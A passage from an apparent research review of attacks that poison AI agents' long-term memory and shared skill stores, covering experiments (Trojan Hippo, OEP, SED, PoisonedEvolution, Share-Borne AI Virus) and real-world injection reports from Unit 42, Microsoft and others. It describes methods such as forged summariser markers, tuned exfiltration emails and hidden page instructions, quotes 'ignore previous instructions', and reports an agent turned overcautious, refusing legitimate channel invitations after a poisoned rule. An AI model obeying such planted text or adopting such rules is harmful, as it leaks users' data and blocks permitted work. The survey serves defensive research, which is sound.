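| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8%, tuned 9% | 25%, tuned 30% |

With the plain text, the agent obeyed the instruction immediately in only 21% to 25% of the series, but four of the five systems stored at least a trace of it almost every time. Each system receives a record of the whole session, including tool results, so it can store an instruction that the agent declined to follow. Mem0 stored less, probably because it uses a language model to extract facts from the record.

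The systems also differ in what they return. In one banking series, Graphiti stored the hostile text word for word, but its search returned only short facts about relationships, which did not include the text. Before tuning, agents that retrieved the hostile text acted on it about a quarter of the time in four systems and 14% of the time in Mem0. Tuning the text raised this share most for Letta, from 24% to 64%.

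An agent that acts on a poisoned entry may record what it did, creating a new poisoned entry. With the tuned texts, 37% to 63% of the tasks that retrieved poison retrieved at least one entry created this way, depending on the system, so deleting the original entry would not be enough to remove the poison. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues add that several entries with the same instruction can make it look like an established requirement. A lesson store that gives more weight to repeated advice might then count one page several times, even if only one agent had read it.

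In a version that was harder for the attacker, the agent's memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, or some 500 messages. The attack then succeeded in 0% to 5.3% of later tasks, though in Memora 45% of the series still had at least one success. Letta, which had the highest rate without the earlier conversations, fell to zero. In a well-filled memory, one bad entry competes with more harmless ones. This may help less with a narrow subject such as failed certificate checks, on which an agent might have only a few lessons.

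### An email tuned to its target

*Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one malicious email can make an email assistant leak private data many sessions later. The assistant reads the email and goes through 100 harmless sessions, then the user mentions something sensitive, such as their tax return. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends the private details to the attacker. It succeeded in 80% to 100% of tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the memory system, and in 15% to 85% with GPT-5-mini. Without long-term memory, the rates were 5% for Gemini and 0% for GPT-5-mini.

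This attacker knows the assistant's system prompt and type of memory, and uses an automated search to improve the email for each combination of topic and memory. Someone who edits a public page cannot do this for every agent that might read it. When the researchers sent the emails tuned for GPT-5-mini unchanged to the larger GPT-5, the rates were 70% and 35% with the two memory systems that keep conversation text, 5% with an explicit list of notes and 0% with Mem0.

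### Correct experiences that do not transfer

The hostile texts so far have contained a command or a falsehood, which a careful checker might find. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both in *OEP* (Obsessive Experience Poisoning). The attacker gives the agent cases in which an unusual method is right for an unusual problem, and each case describes the disaster that follows if the agent does something else. The agent reflects on these cases and writes a general rule.

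In one example, bookings made without a weather check strand a traveller in a hurricane and a skier in a blizzard. The agent concludes that it must check the weather before every booking, and later pays for an unnecessary weather query when a user needs a flight to an indoor meeting. In a medical example, the agent learns to prefer the most dangerous diagnosis and then diagnoses dengue fever in a patient with chikungunya.

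Wang and colleagues planted ten such cases and tested the agent on 350 school mathematics problems, 350 medical exam questions and 114 tool-use requests. The table gives their results for GPT-4o. A tool-use request counts as affected if the agent took unnecessary steps.

| | Mathematics | Medicine | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent wrote the overbroad rule | 77% | 68% | 85% |
| Later tasks affected | 59% | 52% | 72% |
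| Later tasks affected when the cases left out the disasters | 15% | 10% | 18% |

They then added an auditor, a language model that screened the agent's inputs and memories for malicious instructions, factual errors and faulty reasoning. On the mathematics problems, it cut four other attacks to below 15% but reduced OEP only from 59% to 40%, even though its instructions told it to look for narrow rules presented as general principles.

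The attack relies on invented disasters and mostly fails without them, so these results do not quite show that true lessons are enough to poison an agent. A checker that could find out whether the hurricane had happened might do better than the auditor. The attacker is also a user who submits the cases directly. A web page of genuine but unrepresentative accident reports might have the same effect, but Wang and colleagues did not test one. When they mixed the planted cases with ordinary ones, the attack had little effect at low shares of planted cases and became much stronger as the share approached 100%. An agent that reflects on a month of varied work should therefore be harder to mislead than one that reflects on ten planted cases in a row.

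Summarising made this attack stronger, the opposite of the result in *Zombie Agents*. On the mathematics problems, agents that first turned the cases into a rule went wrong 59% of the time, compared with 47% for agents that saw the cases but didn't write a rule. Summarising can protect against some hostile content because it tends to drop commands unrelated to the task, but it can also strengthen an attack by turning a vivid case into a general principle.

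More capable models were not more resistant. GPT-4o-mini went wrong on 31% of the mathematics problems, about half GPT-4o's rate. With GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw, accuracy on these problems fell from 99% to 29%, though on the medical questions it fell only from 93% to 69%. Wang and colleagues think stronger models apply a bad rule more faithfully because they are better at reflecting and following instructions. Two defences reduced the error rate on the mathematics problems. It fell to 37% when the agent looked for further cases before writing a rule, and to 29% when several agents debated the rule first.

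### A harmful rule learned from a genuine attack

Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, describe a case in which even the harmful event is real. They studied SED (Self-Evolving Defense), a program that protects an agent by learning from attacks. After each episode, a language model judges whether the agent did something harmful. If so, SED writes a security rule and applies it from then on.

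The attacker hides an instruction in content that the agent reads in Slack, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeys, and SED correctly classifies the episode as harmful. The right lesson would be to refuse membership changes requested by untrusted content. SED sometimes writes a broader rule that treats membership changes as unsafe no matter who requests them, and the agent then refuses to make them for its own users.

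Noor and Jiang ran the experiment ten times with a Nemotron model as the agent. Without the attack, it completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people. After a single poisoned episode, it completed 18 and refused at least one request in every run. In a second batch of ten runs, it completed 26 of 50. The agent did no worse on unrelated tasks, and the original attack failed in all 60 later attempts, so a company that tested only the agent's security would see nothing wrong. During further harmless use, the success rate recovered to 60–65%, but the rule stayed in memory.

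More direct attempts to corrupt SED all failed. For example, forged logs and receipts that reported harmful actions fooled the judge in none of ten cases, because it relied on what the agent had actually done. The attack that worked gave the judge a true record, so checking the facts behind the rule would confirm them. A provenance label would trace the rule to a real attack, which a security team might take as a reason to trust the rule.

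The same failure can occur without an attacker. The judge sometimes labelled legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as harmful, and SED could then learn a restrictive rule from them. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

Two remedies address the scope of the rule. Showing SED a similar but legitimate request alongside the attack raised the success rate in the second batch from 52% to 82%. An automatic check, which tests each new rule against invented legitimate requests and narrows any rule that blocks them, raised it to 88%. With the model gpt-oss-120b, showing a similar legitimate request worked better than the automatic check, with success rates of 72% and 60%, compared with 44% when neither was used.

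### Resistance in newer models

SED cannot learn anything if the agent never obeys the attacker. Noor and Jiang tried their hidden instructions on GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, in eight Slack and eight banking tests per model, and neither model ever obeyed. Nemotron obeyed in 15 of its 16 tests. The choice of model can therefore determine whether attacks that need obedience work at all.

Developers report large improvements. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figure for how often that model withstands indirect injection. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an outside benchmark of such attacks. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, browser agents running Anthropic's Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 scenarios. On a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded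 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. An earlier Decoder article, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, gives 33.6% for ten attempts against Opus 4.5, though the two Gray Swan tests may not be the same.

A model that resists attacks in one setting may not resist them in another. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the cumulative success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The cumulative rate matters more for an edited page because each agent that reads the page gives the attacker another attempt. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including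 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in the subject, but its claim is consistent with low, nonzero failure rates.

These tests mostly measure whether a model carries out an instruction it should have ignored, but an edited page need not contain an instruction. The OEP results for GPT-5.4 suggest that resistance to commands is a poor measure of what an agent will store, as does the fact that GPT-5.6 Luna's memory kept traces of instructions the model had not followed.

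### Whether copies of one agent fail together

Nearly all of these figures are averages over many texts, each given to one agent. As in the earlier voting example, an average of 20% does not show whether agents that read the same page fail independently or all together.

The evidence on whether agents react alike to the same poisoned page is thin and mixed. Noor and Jiang repeated one attack on one model, and in 47 of 48 attempts the hostile episode entered SED's learning process, so the outcome was nearly uniform, at least for agents that start from the same state. Piet and colleagues varied the starting state by running their tests 20 times, each time with the 100 harmless sessions in a different random order. In the memory that keeps recent conversation, the attack succeeded in every test in 14 runs and much less often in the other six. Agents with different histories may therefore react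 differently to the same page, even if they run the same model.

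## Experiments on lesson stores fed by many agents

A lesson in an agent's own memory mainly affects the people that agent works for. A shared store also needs a way to choose which of many agents' records become lessons for everyone, and an attacker can target that choice.

### How SkillClaw turns sessions into shared skills

In *SkillClaw*, a central engine writes the skills and decides on updates in a daily cycle. During the day, the system records each session in full, including tool calls, error messages and the user's replies, because a wrong argument or a missed step often doesn't show in the final answer. It then groups the sessions by the skill they used. For each skill, a language model called the evolver reads the successful and failed sessions together, keeps the parts that worked and tries to repair the parts that failed. It can refine the skill, create a new one, or skip the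 update if the evidence is weak. Sessions that used no skill form a separate group, which the evolver searches for procedures worth teaching.

The developers pool sessions because one user rarely produces enough evidence to tell a general improvement from a personal quirk. Recurrence across users therefore counts in a pattern's favour.

At night, the system uses idle users' machines to run the old and new versions of a skill on relevant tasks from that day. A language model compares the results, and the new version replaces the old one only if it does better on task success and stability. All agents receive it the next day. The developers, who simulated eight users over six days, conclude that the deployed skills do not get worse over time. That conclusion covers only task success and stability, so a skill that recommends turning off the certificate check would probably pass, as it would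 with the held-out tasks described earlier.

### Three poisoned records in a batch of 30

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, tested whether a contributor could get a harmful instruction into a shared skill just by submitting session records. In their attack, PoisonedEvolution, the attacker can read the current skill but cannot edit it or see other users' sessions or the evolver's prompt.

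The attacker starts from a genuine session in which an agent completed a spreadsheet task. The attacker keeps the task and the successful result but rewrites the middle so that some requirement blocks progress, the agent does what the attacker wants to teach, and the task then succeeds. The attacker repeats this for several tasks, varying the wording but not the behaviour. Chen and colleagues tried four behaviours, which represented leaking data, deleting files, installing packages from the attacker's server and skipping safety checks. They used harmless stand-ins for the addresses and file paths.

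Each trial gave SkillClaw's evolver 30 session records, three of them poisoned, and ran one update. Across six language models used as the evolver, the poisoned behaviour entered the skill in 546 of 600 trials (91%). The rate was 70% for GPT-5.4 and 100% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-122B. Skipping safety checks entered the skill most often (146 of 150 trials), and changing the package server least often (124 of 150).

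Chen and colleagues repeated the test on Trace2Skill, a system that analyses successful and failed sessions separately and merges the findings in stages. The poisoned records were failed sessions in which the absence of the harmful behaviour seemed to explain the failure. The behaviour entered the skill in 369 of 600 trials. Advice to skip safety checks entered it in only 28 of 150 trials, a lower rate than in the earlier test, probably because relaxing a check does not look like a fix for a failed task.

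These figures are for the evolver alone, because Chen and colleagues turned off SkillClaw's optional quality judge and its pre-publication test. They counted a trial as successful if the text appeared in the skill, and did not run agents that used the skill.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce the attack in *SkillPoison*. They tried PoisonedEvolution nine times on Trace2Skill and nine times on a system called AutoSkill, and it never produced a skill with the complete target behaviour. Trace2Skill rejected all nine attempts as unsafe. Eighteen attempts are few compared with 1,200, and Chen and colleagues' harmless stand-ins may have given the models less reason to refuse. Still, the 91% probably depends a good deal on the model and on how harmful the behaviour looks.

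### Why recurrence helps the attacker

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned records and the size of the batch, using one evolver.

| Records in the batch | Poisoned records | Poisoned share | Trials in which the behaviour entered the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 3.3% | 5 of 25 |
| 30 | 2 | 6.7% | 21 of 25 |
| 30 | 3 | 10% | 25 of 25 |
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 25 of 25 |
| 100 | 3 | 3% | 22 of 25 |
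| 100 | 1 | 1% | 0 of 5 |

The attack succeeded in 20% of trials with one record in 30 and in 88% with three in 100, although these shares are almost the same. The number of records that agree seems to matter much more than their share of the batch, whereas the guarantees for robust aggregation depend on the share.

In federated learning, a trimmed mean would remove three extreme values out of 30 because the other 27 clients also send a value for the same parameter. Even a client with nothing to teach about that parameter sends a number close to zero, which counts against the outliers. But a session that never mentions a package server gives the evolver no evidence either way. The 27 clean sessions don't mention the attacker's behaviour, so the evolver has three records in favour of it and none against.

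The two methods also need very different amounts of agreement. With 30 gradients and f = 3, Krum scores each gradient by its distance to its 25 nearest neighbours, so three colluding clients cannot score well just by being close to one another. The evolver usually needed only two matching records. Requiring 25 would not work, because hardly any useful lesson comes up in 25 of 30 sessions. Chen and colleagues also note that such a system should ignore accidents, but that repeated poisoned evidence looks just like the experience it is meant to learn from.

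Recurrence alone did not reliably get the attacker's behaviour into the skill. The behaviour entered in 8 of 25 trials when the attacker inserted it at one point in a session without linking it to the outcome, and in 11 of 25 when the attacker spread it in fragments over several records. It entered in every trial when the records presented it as the reason the task succeeded.

### What carries over to honest relays

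The evolver reads records and has no information about why anyone submitted them. Three honest sessions would therefore have the same effect as three malicious ones with the same content, so this part of the result applies directly to honest agents. Chen and colleagues also name compromised upstream environments, whose content ends up in session records, as another route into systems such as Trace2Skill. An edited web page is one such environment. Chen and colleagues did not test this route, though, and the attacker wrote every poisoned record in their experiments.

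The claim that honest agents would produce records that work as well is therefore an inference. The running example gives some reason to expect it, because an agent whose install fails and which then follows the page's advice produces a session with an obstacle, the attacker's behaviour and a success, in that order, without anyone rewriting it. The attacker would also have enough records. If one in ten sessions about failed installs came from a relay, a batch of 30 would contain at least two sessions from relays 82% of the time. However, some agents would refuse the advice or mention its risks, and an evolver that read those sessions would have evidence against it.

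Other experiments come closer to testing records written by honest agents. In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who can only submit tasks, so the poisoned records come from the victim agent's own work on those tasks. The attacker writes each task's instructions and reference answer, and so has more control than someone who edits a web page. The attacker aims to plant a backdoor that a trigger in a later task activates.

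Lin and colleagues found that a rule inserted into a skill has no effect unless the agent loads that skill and follows the rule. A simple version of the attack, which used only the final success rate to improve the tasks, succeeded 28.8% of the time on average and never in three of eight settings. In one case, a revision doubled how often the rule entered the skills, from 40% to 80%, but the agent then stopped loading the skill containing it. PoisonedEvolution's 91% is therefore an upper limit on how often the poisoned skill would do harm. The full method, BadEvolve, diagnoses which step failed before revising the tasks, and did substantially better than the simple version.

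Zhang and colleagues' own attack uses only records of tasks that an agent solved correctly. The attacker selects sessions in which some behaviour was right for the task, so that the evolver learns the behaviour but not the conditions under which it is right. Zhang and colleagues report a success rate of 95.7%. The learned rule resembles the overbroad weather rule described earlier, but the evidence for it comes from successful work instead of invented disasters. The attacker also adds notes on why the behaviour mattered. Someone who edits a page can neither choose the sessions nor add notes to them, though a page might steer many agents toward the same narrow set of cases.

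### A gate that counts users

Chen and colleagues tested a gate that a pattern must pass before it enters a skill. The gate requires support from at least three users and three clusters of contributors. It also rejects patterns that get most of their support from one contributor or cluster, and it penalises records that share a lot of text. When all the poisoned records came from one cluster, the gate stopped all 25 cases in which the poisoning would otherwise have succeeded. It let through the one legitimate pattern they tested, which was supported by five varied sessions. Chen and colleagues call the result preliminary. They assumed that the system could already group the records correctly, and they note that coordinated fake users might imitate diversity.

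The edited page's advice passes this gate without anyone having to imitate independent users. The 30 agents that recorded it work for different people on different projects and describe the problem in their own words, so no user dominates, the texts overlap little, and the lesson has ten times the required number of users.

The same rule would work better if it counted the sources behind the records. In the table, only the first-row result under "Gate that counts users" comes from an experiment, and the other results follow from the rule.

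| Support for the lesson | Gate that counts users | Gate that counts sources |
|---|---|---|
| Three poisoned records from one cluster | Stops it | Stops it if the records name one source |
| Ten colluding agents with varied, invented sessions | Probably lets it through | Lets it through if they invent sources too |
| 30 relays of one edited page | Lets it through | Stops it |
| 30 relays of advice that an attacker copied to three sites | Lets it through | Lets it through |
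| One specialist's correct lesson about a rare tool | Stops it | Stops it |

Counting sources helps most against a single popular page, but it requires a provenance label on each record. Both versions reject the specialist, much as the trimmed mean discarded the only client with examples of sevens.

### A malicious member of a team

An insider can plant a record without fake accounts. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026), three agents debated questions for two rounds, and the system saved the record of each debate that ended in a correct answer. One malicious agent wanted the team to give a particular wrong answer to a later question. In up to three of the ten earlier debates, it helped the team reach the right answer but added a note to its own contribution. The note described the later question and gave a "correction" that applied only to that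 question. Because the team got the earlier question right, the system saved the whole record, including the note, as a success.

The table gives the share of later questions whose answers changed from the right one to the attacker's wrong one. Ahn and Chang used GPT-5.4 nano with two memory systems. One is a simple memory that returns the three most similar records, and the other, G-Memory, organises past experience and returns it more selectively.

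| Memory and question set | Attacker argues in the later debate, no planted record | Planted record, attacker absent | Planted record and attacker present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, reasoning questions | 3.6% | 22.9% | 32.5% |
| Simple, common misconceptions | 18.1% | 60.2% | 79.5% |
| Simple, medical questions | 11.9% | 49.3% | 79.1% |
| G-Memory, reasoning questions | 2.5% | 9.9% | 22.2% |
| G-Memory, common misconceptions | 25.3% | 13.9% | 34.2% |
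| G-Memory, medical questions | 10.5% | 18.4% | 39.5% |

The column with the attacker absent is relevant to honest relays because everyone in the later debate is honest. In five of the six rows, the record alone did more damage than an agent arguing the same claim in the debate. Ahn and Chang attribute this to credibility, since the recorded claim looks like part of the team's own past successes. Answers were harder to corrupt when the agents could work them out for themselves.

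An honest majority did not protect the team. One bad agent in three is below the limit of one half, and the other two can outvote it in a debate. But the system gives the saved record to all three agents before the later debate begins, so the honest agents have already seen the attacker's claim.

### Spread through documents that people asked for

Agents can pass on poisoned text without sharing a store. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes simulated workplaces and households in which each person has their own assistant with a private memory. People exchange documents that their assistants read, write and edit for them. The attacker plants hidden instructions in one document. An assistant that reads it may save the instructions to its memory and later put them into a document it writes for its user, which a colleague's assistant then reads.

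In the larger simulations, the attack reached 60% to 80% of the assistants when they ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and the longest chains had eight steps. No user or assistant was malicious, and the users had authorised all the reading and writing. f was therefore zero throughout if it counts only malicious participants.

In the main experiments, hidden instructions told each assistant to send new documents to a service run by the attacker, which inserted a fresh copy of the attack and returned them. When assistants have to reproduce the attack text from memory, they paraphrase or drop parts of it, and the attack weakens at every step. Blocking connections to unknown outside services would stop assistants from using the attacker's service. The spread also depends on assistants obeying instructions that their users did not give, which newer models are better at resisting.

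A lesson such as "turn off the certificate check" survives paraphrase because it is short and only its meaning matters. It also reaches every reader of a shared store in one step, whereas a message passed along a chain of agents must survive every hand-off. If each hand-off worked 80% of the time, only 17% of chains would last for eight hand-offs.

### Contamination with no attacker

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that serve several users from one shared memory or conversation history, with no attacker present. In its example, one user asks a hospital database agent how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this definition. When another user asks the same question but means the calendar year, the agent applies the saved definition without mentioning it and gives a wrong count.

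Yang, Li and colleagues wrote conventions of this kind, each correct for the user who introduced it, and paired each one with up to three related requests from other users. The GPT-4o agent could handle all of these requests without the convention in its memory. With the convention there, the result changed in 60% and 71% of runs on two hospital databases and 57% of runs in a simulated Slack workspace. The researchers chose pairs likely to cause errors, so the rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

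In federated-learning terms, these users are heterogeneous but not corrupted. Each is right about their own case, so no value of f describes the problem. Averaging would dilute one user's convention, but an agent that retrieves a single matching record applies it in full. SkillClaw instead merges records, which protects better against a lone bad entry. One poisoned record in 30 entered its skill in only a fifth of trials.

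Yang, Li and colleagues then had a language model remove user-specific conventions from each record before saving it. Contamination fell from 57% to 6% in the Slack workspace, but only from 71% to 33% on one of the hospital databases. The database agent's records include program code, and a convention such as a rounding rule can remain in the code after the model removes the sentence explaining it.

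### Skills that outlive their records

Once a store has turned poisoned records into a skill, deleting the records may not stop the harm. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave poisoned session records to a system that extracts skills and stores them in a separate library. On 25 test tasks, the system picked a skill that led to a policy violation 10 times, and it still did so 8 times after the researchers deleted the original records. A language-model judge flagged 98.5% of the poisoned records as harmful, but only 11.4% of the skills extracted from them. The test used one model and counted violations by pattern matching and a language-model judge, without carrying out the harmful actions. In the running example, the company's agents might keep turning off the check even after the company corrected the page and deleted all 30 harmful records.

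### The feedback loop

As the tests on single agents showed, an agent that acts on a poisoned entry may record a new one. In a shared store, these new records can look like independent support for the lesson. Suppose the company corrects the troubleshooting page after a month, when 30 agents have recorded its advice. The 40 agents that never read the page now retrieve the lesson, and 20 of them use it to complete an install and record the success. The store then holds 50 records supporting the lesson. Even a gate that counts sources would treat the 20 new records as independent, unless each record also lists the lessons the agent was using.

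Chen and colleagues describe this loop but did not measure it, since their experiments stop after one update. None of the other experiments covers it in a store that many agents feed. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) made the closest measurement in *EVOMAL*, which studied coding agents that write new tools by imitating ones in a library. They added eight malicious tools to a library of 232 harmless ones and gave an agent 153 programming tasks. A new malicious copy entered the library on 20% to 42% of the tasks, depending on the model. This rate is the retrieval rate multiplied by the copying rate. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a planted tool appeared among the retrieved examples on 78.4% of tasks, and the agent copied it in 53.3% of those cases, which gives 41.8%.

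Wu and colleagues then removed the planted tools and continued for five rounds, each time replacing half of the remaining library with the agent's own tools. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the rate rose to 68%, higher than when the planted tools stayed in the library. It rose slightly with Gemma 4, held steady with Devstral, declined slowly with GPT-OSS, and collapsed immediately with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had copied most readily, but it wrote tools so specific to one task that later tasks never retrieved them. Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote generic tools, which later tasks kept retrieving. A lesson about failed installs is fairly generic, so it might persist in the same way.

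However, this experiment measures copying, not the accumulation of apparently independent evidence. Only one model wrote to each library, and the planted tools contained comments with instructions for the agent to copy them word for word. Without these comments and the other features meant to encourage copying, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still copied the malicious code on 11% of tasks.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, looked for the loop through evidence, in which a mistaken rule shapes an agent's session, the session goes into memory, and the agent later derives the same mistake from it, even if someone has deleted the original rule. They again studied single agents without an attacker. They flagged a rule as bad if tasks that retrieved it succeeded less often than tasks that did not. In most of six settings, rules derived from sessions that had used a flagged rule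 were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. They caution that this does not show cause, since hard tasks could produce both bad rules and low success rates.

In a controlled comparison, agents that wrote guidance for one task and then discarded it did better in all four settings than agents that stored it, by 3 to 28 points. This supports keeping records and discarding the rules, but the gain could come from avoiding direct reuse of bad rules as well as from breaking the loop.

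An agent's scoring of its own work can speed up the loop. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, found that agents scoring their own past answers give inflated scores to wrong ones. If the chance of retrieving a record is proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is its score and T sets how strongly scores matter, raising a wrong record's score from 0 to b multiplies its weight by e^(b/T). With b = 0.8 and T = 0.5, the wrong record gets about five times the weight it should have. Even if the score has no effect on retrieval, the agent may trust a high-scoring record more.

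On a test of database queries, agents with self-scored memory were right 54.0% of the time, compared with 52.4% for agents without memory and 56.9% when the researchers corrected the scores. The inflated scores therefore reduced the benefit of memory. Asadolahi and colleagues prove that a correction can work only if its errors are sufficiently independent of the agent's own. Stronger models and models from other families failed this condition in their tests because they tended to make the same mistakes as the agent. The researchers recommend using another kind of evidence, such as the results of running the code, though that would not expose the bad lesson about failed installs.

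## Reports from deployed systems

The experiments so far used memories and stores that researchers had set up for the purpose. Security teams have also searched real websites and email and found text that targets AI agents. Ordinary businesses that want to be recommended are the most open about trying to write to other people's assistants.

### Companies that ask to be remembered

In February, Microsoft (2026) described a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. A website offers a "Summarize with AI" button that links to the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary of the page, followed by an instruction to remember the site as, for example, a trusted source for citations. The visitor gets the summary and may never notice the instruction.

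Microsoft researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services, and one of the businesses sold security products. Most of the prompts were meant to make an AI assistant treat the company as a trusted or authoritative source, but the most aggressive contained whole passages of marketing copy. Adding such prompts to a website takes little skill, since a freely available package called CiteMET creates the buttons.

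These figures count prompts, and Microsoft does not say how many people clicked or how many memories changed. When its researchers tried the method with a made-up website, the assistant saved the site in its memory as a trusted source. Results with real prompts varied between assistants and over time, and some previously reported behaviour in Microsoft's own Copilot no longer occurred. The harms in the report are hypothetical, such as a finance chief signing a large contract with a vendor that was added to the assistant's memory by an earlier click.

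The user and the assistant are both honest here. Each memory belongs to one person, but the same button serves every visitor, so one company can reach many memories. If those assistants also wrote to an employer's lesson store, the store would receive the same recommendation from many honest employees. Recording where each lesson came from might not help, because the instruction reaches the assistant in the user's own message, and the assistant would probably name the user as the source.

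Microsoft also points out that many of these sites have comment sections, so an assistant that has learned to trust a site may trust what strangers post there.

### A web page that altered a travel assistant's memory

*When AI Remembers Too Much*, published by Unit 42 in October 2025, showed that planted text can do more than advertise. Unit 42 is the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It used Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI agents, to build a travel assistant that could book trips and read web pages. When a session ended, a language model summarised it, and the summary became part of the assistant's standing instructions in later sessions.

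In the demonstration, an attacker persuades a user to have the assistant read a guide to national parks. Hidden text below the guide targets the summariser, not the live conversation. The summariser receives the whole session as one text, with markers where the conversation begins and ends. The page contains a forged end marker, the attacker's instructions, a forged start marker and an invented exchange that repeats the instructions. The summariser treats the instructions as part of its own and puts them in the summary under a made-up topic, "validation goal".

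The assistant's answer about the parks looks normal. When the user books a trip several days later, the assistant makes the booking but also sends the details to the attacker's server by putting them in a web address and opening it.

This is an honest relay through the summary channel that Dash and colleagues later tested. The only victim was Unit 42's own test user, and Unit 42 had given each user a separate memory to limit a compromise to one person. If all customers had shared one memory, a single customer's visit to the page could have put the instructions into everyone's sessions.

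The demonstration shows that a page can get into an agent's long-term memory through an ordinary product's default summariser, but it covers only one successful attack and gives no success rate. It was also run without Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's optional filter. Amazon told Unit 42 that turning on the filter's protection against prompt attacks is effective, and Unit 42 accepts that the built-in protections can stop this particular attack.

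### Attacks on live websites

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a deployed advertisement checker. It also lists 12 other cases from real websites, including pages with instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, delete a database, praise a spa in Costa Rica, or print the word "cabbage" five million times.

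As Unit 42 describes them, all 13 attacks target what the agent does while reading the page, not its memory. Unit 42 lists the most common aims as irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%), but doesn't give the total behind these percentages. They are very close to 6, 3 and 2 out of 21, but would also fit a larger sample.

Two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler more closely resemble the edited troubleshooting page. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, one site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. The attackers first pushed both sites up the search results so that agents would be more likely to find them, which meant they didn't need to edit anyone else's page.

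Forcepoint, another security company, found ten more sets of hidden instructions. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani says that the damage depends on the agent's privileges, and that a browser assistant that can only summarise is low-risk. That is reasonable for an agent working alone, but if the summary goes into a lesson store, agents with far greater privileges may act on it. Forcepoint also lists what an attacker might want an assistant to remember, including a fake support contact, a fake approval chain and "a preference that weakens security". The certificate lesson would belong in the last group, but the list describes possible attacks, not real ones.

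### How common the instructions are

The security companies' reports don't say how many pages they examined, but Khodayari and colleagues do for Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They confirmed instructions aimed at AI on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about eight per million, spread over 285 of 24.8 million sites. An agent that read 50 random pages would have about a 0.04% chance of finding such a page. The earlier exposure calculation assumed attackers had poisoned 2% of the pages on a fleet's topics, about 2,500 times the rate for the web as a whole. Attackers could still reach 2% on a narrow subject they chose to target, but that would be unusual.

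The site's own operator had usually added the text.

| Who added the text | Share of instances | Pages | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 80.6% | 7,491 | 179 |
| Someone whose content the site hosts, such as a job advertiser | 17.6% | 2,058 | 25 |
| A user, in a comment or forum post | 1.8% | 127 | 81 |

The running example, in which an outsider changes a page that others trust, most resembles the last row, which is about one page in nine million.

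Many of the operators were defending themselves. Across the archive and two smaller sources, Khodayari and colleagues counted about 4,100 instances meant to protect personal data or copyright and 3,100 meant to expose bots. The largest group, about 8,900, was meant to disrupt the agent, mostly by making it produce garbage. Only 13 of some 15,400 instances were meant to extract data. The 542 instances most similar to Microsoft's cases were on two sites and instructed the model to treat the page as the authoritative source on its subject.

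The text tends to stay online. Of the pages with an archived version from a year earlier, 66% already contained it then. A store could therefore keep receiving the same bad lesson from new readers long after someone deleted the first copy.

Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. They searched for about 4,000 known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and then checked the matches. More than half of those in the archive were harmless, often tutorials or articles about the attack. A page that only recommends turning off the certificate check contains none of these phrases, so the search would have missed it. The rate of eight per million therefore covers commands to AI systems but not false advice. Counting false advice would mean checking whether each page's recommendations are sound, which is much harder than searching a billion pages for known phrases.

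Google scanned the same archive and published its results in April 2026. It found mostly pranks, search promotion, notes meant to improve AI summaries, and efforts to keep AI readers away, including one site that lured AI readers to a page that never finished loading. The few attempts at theft were crude. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600.

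Unit 42 concludes from its own data that attackers are already using the technique in earnest. Google mostly saw individual site owners experimenting, though it expects the attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated. Khodayari and colleagues found 13 extraction attempts in a much larger collection, which fits Google's observations better. Google and Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, both have a commercial interest in how serious the threat appears, since Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such pages and Google sells the AI systems that read them.

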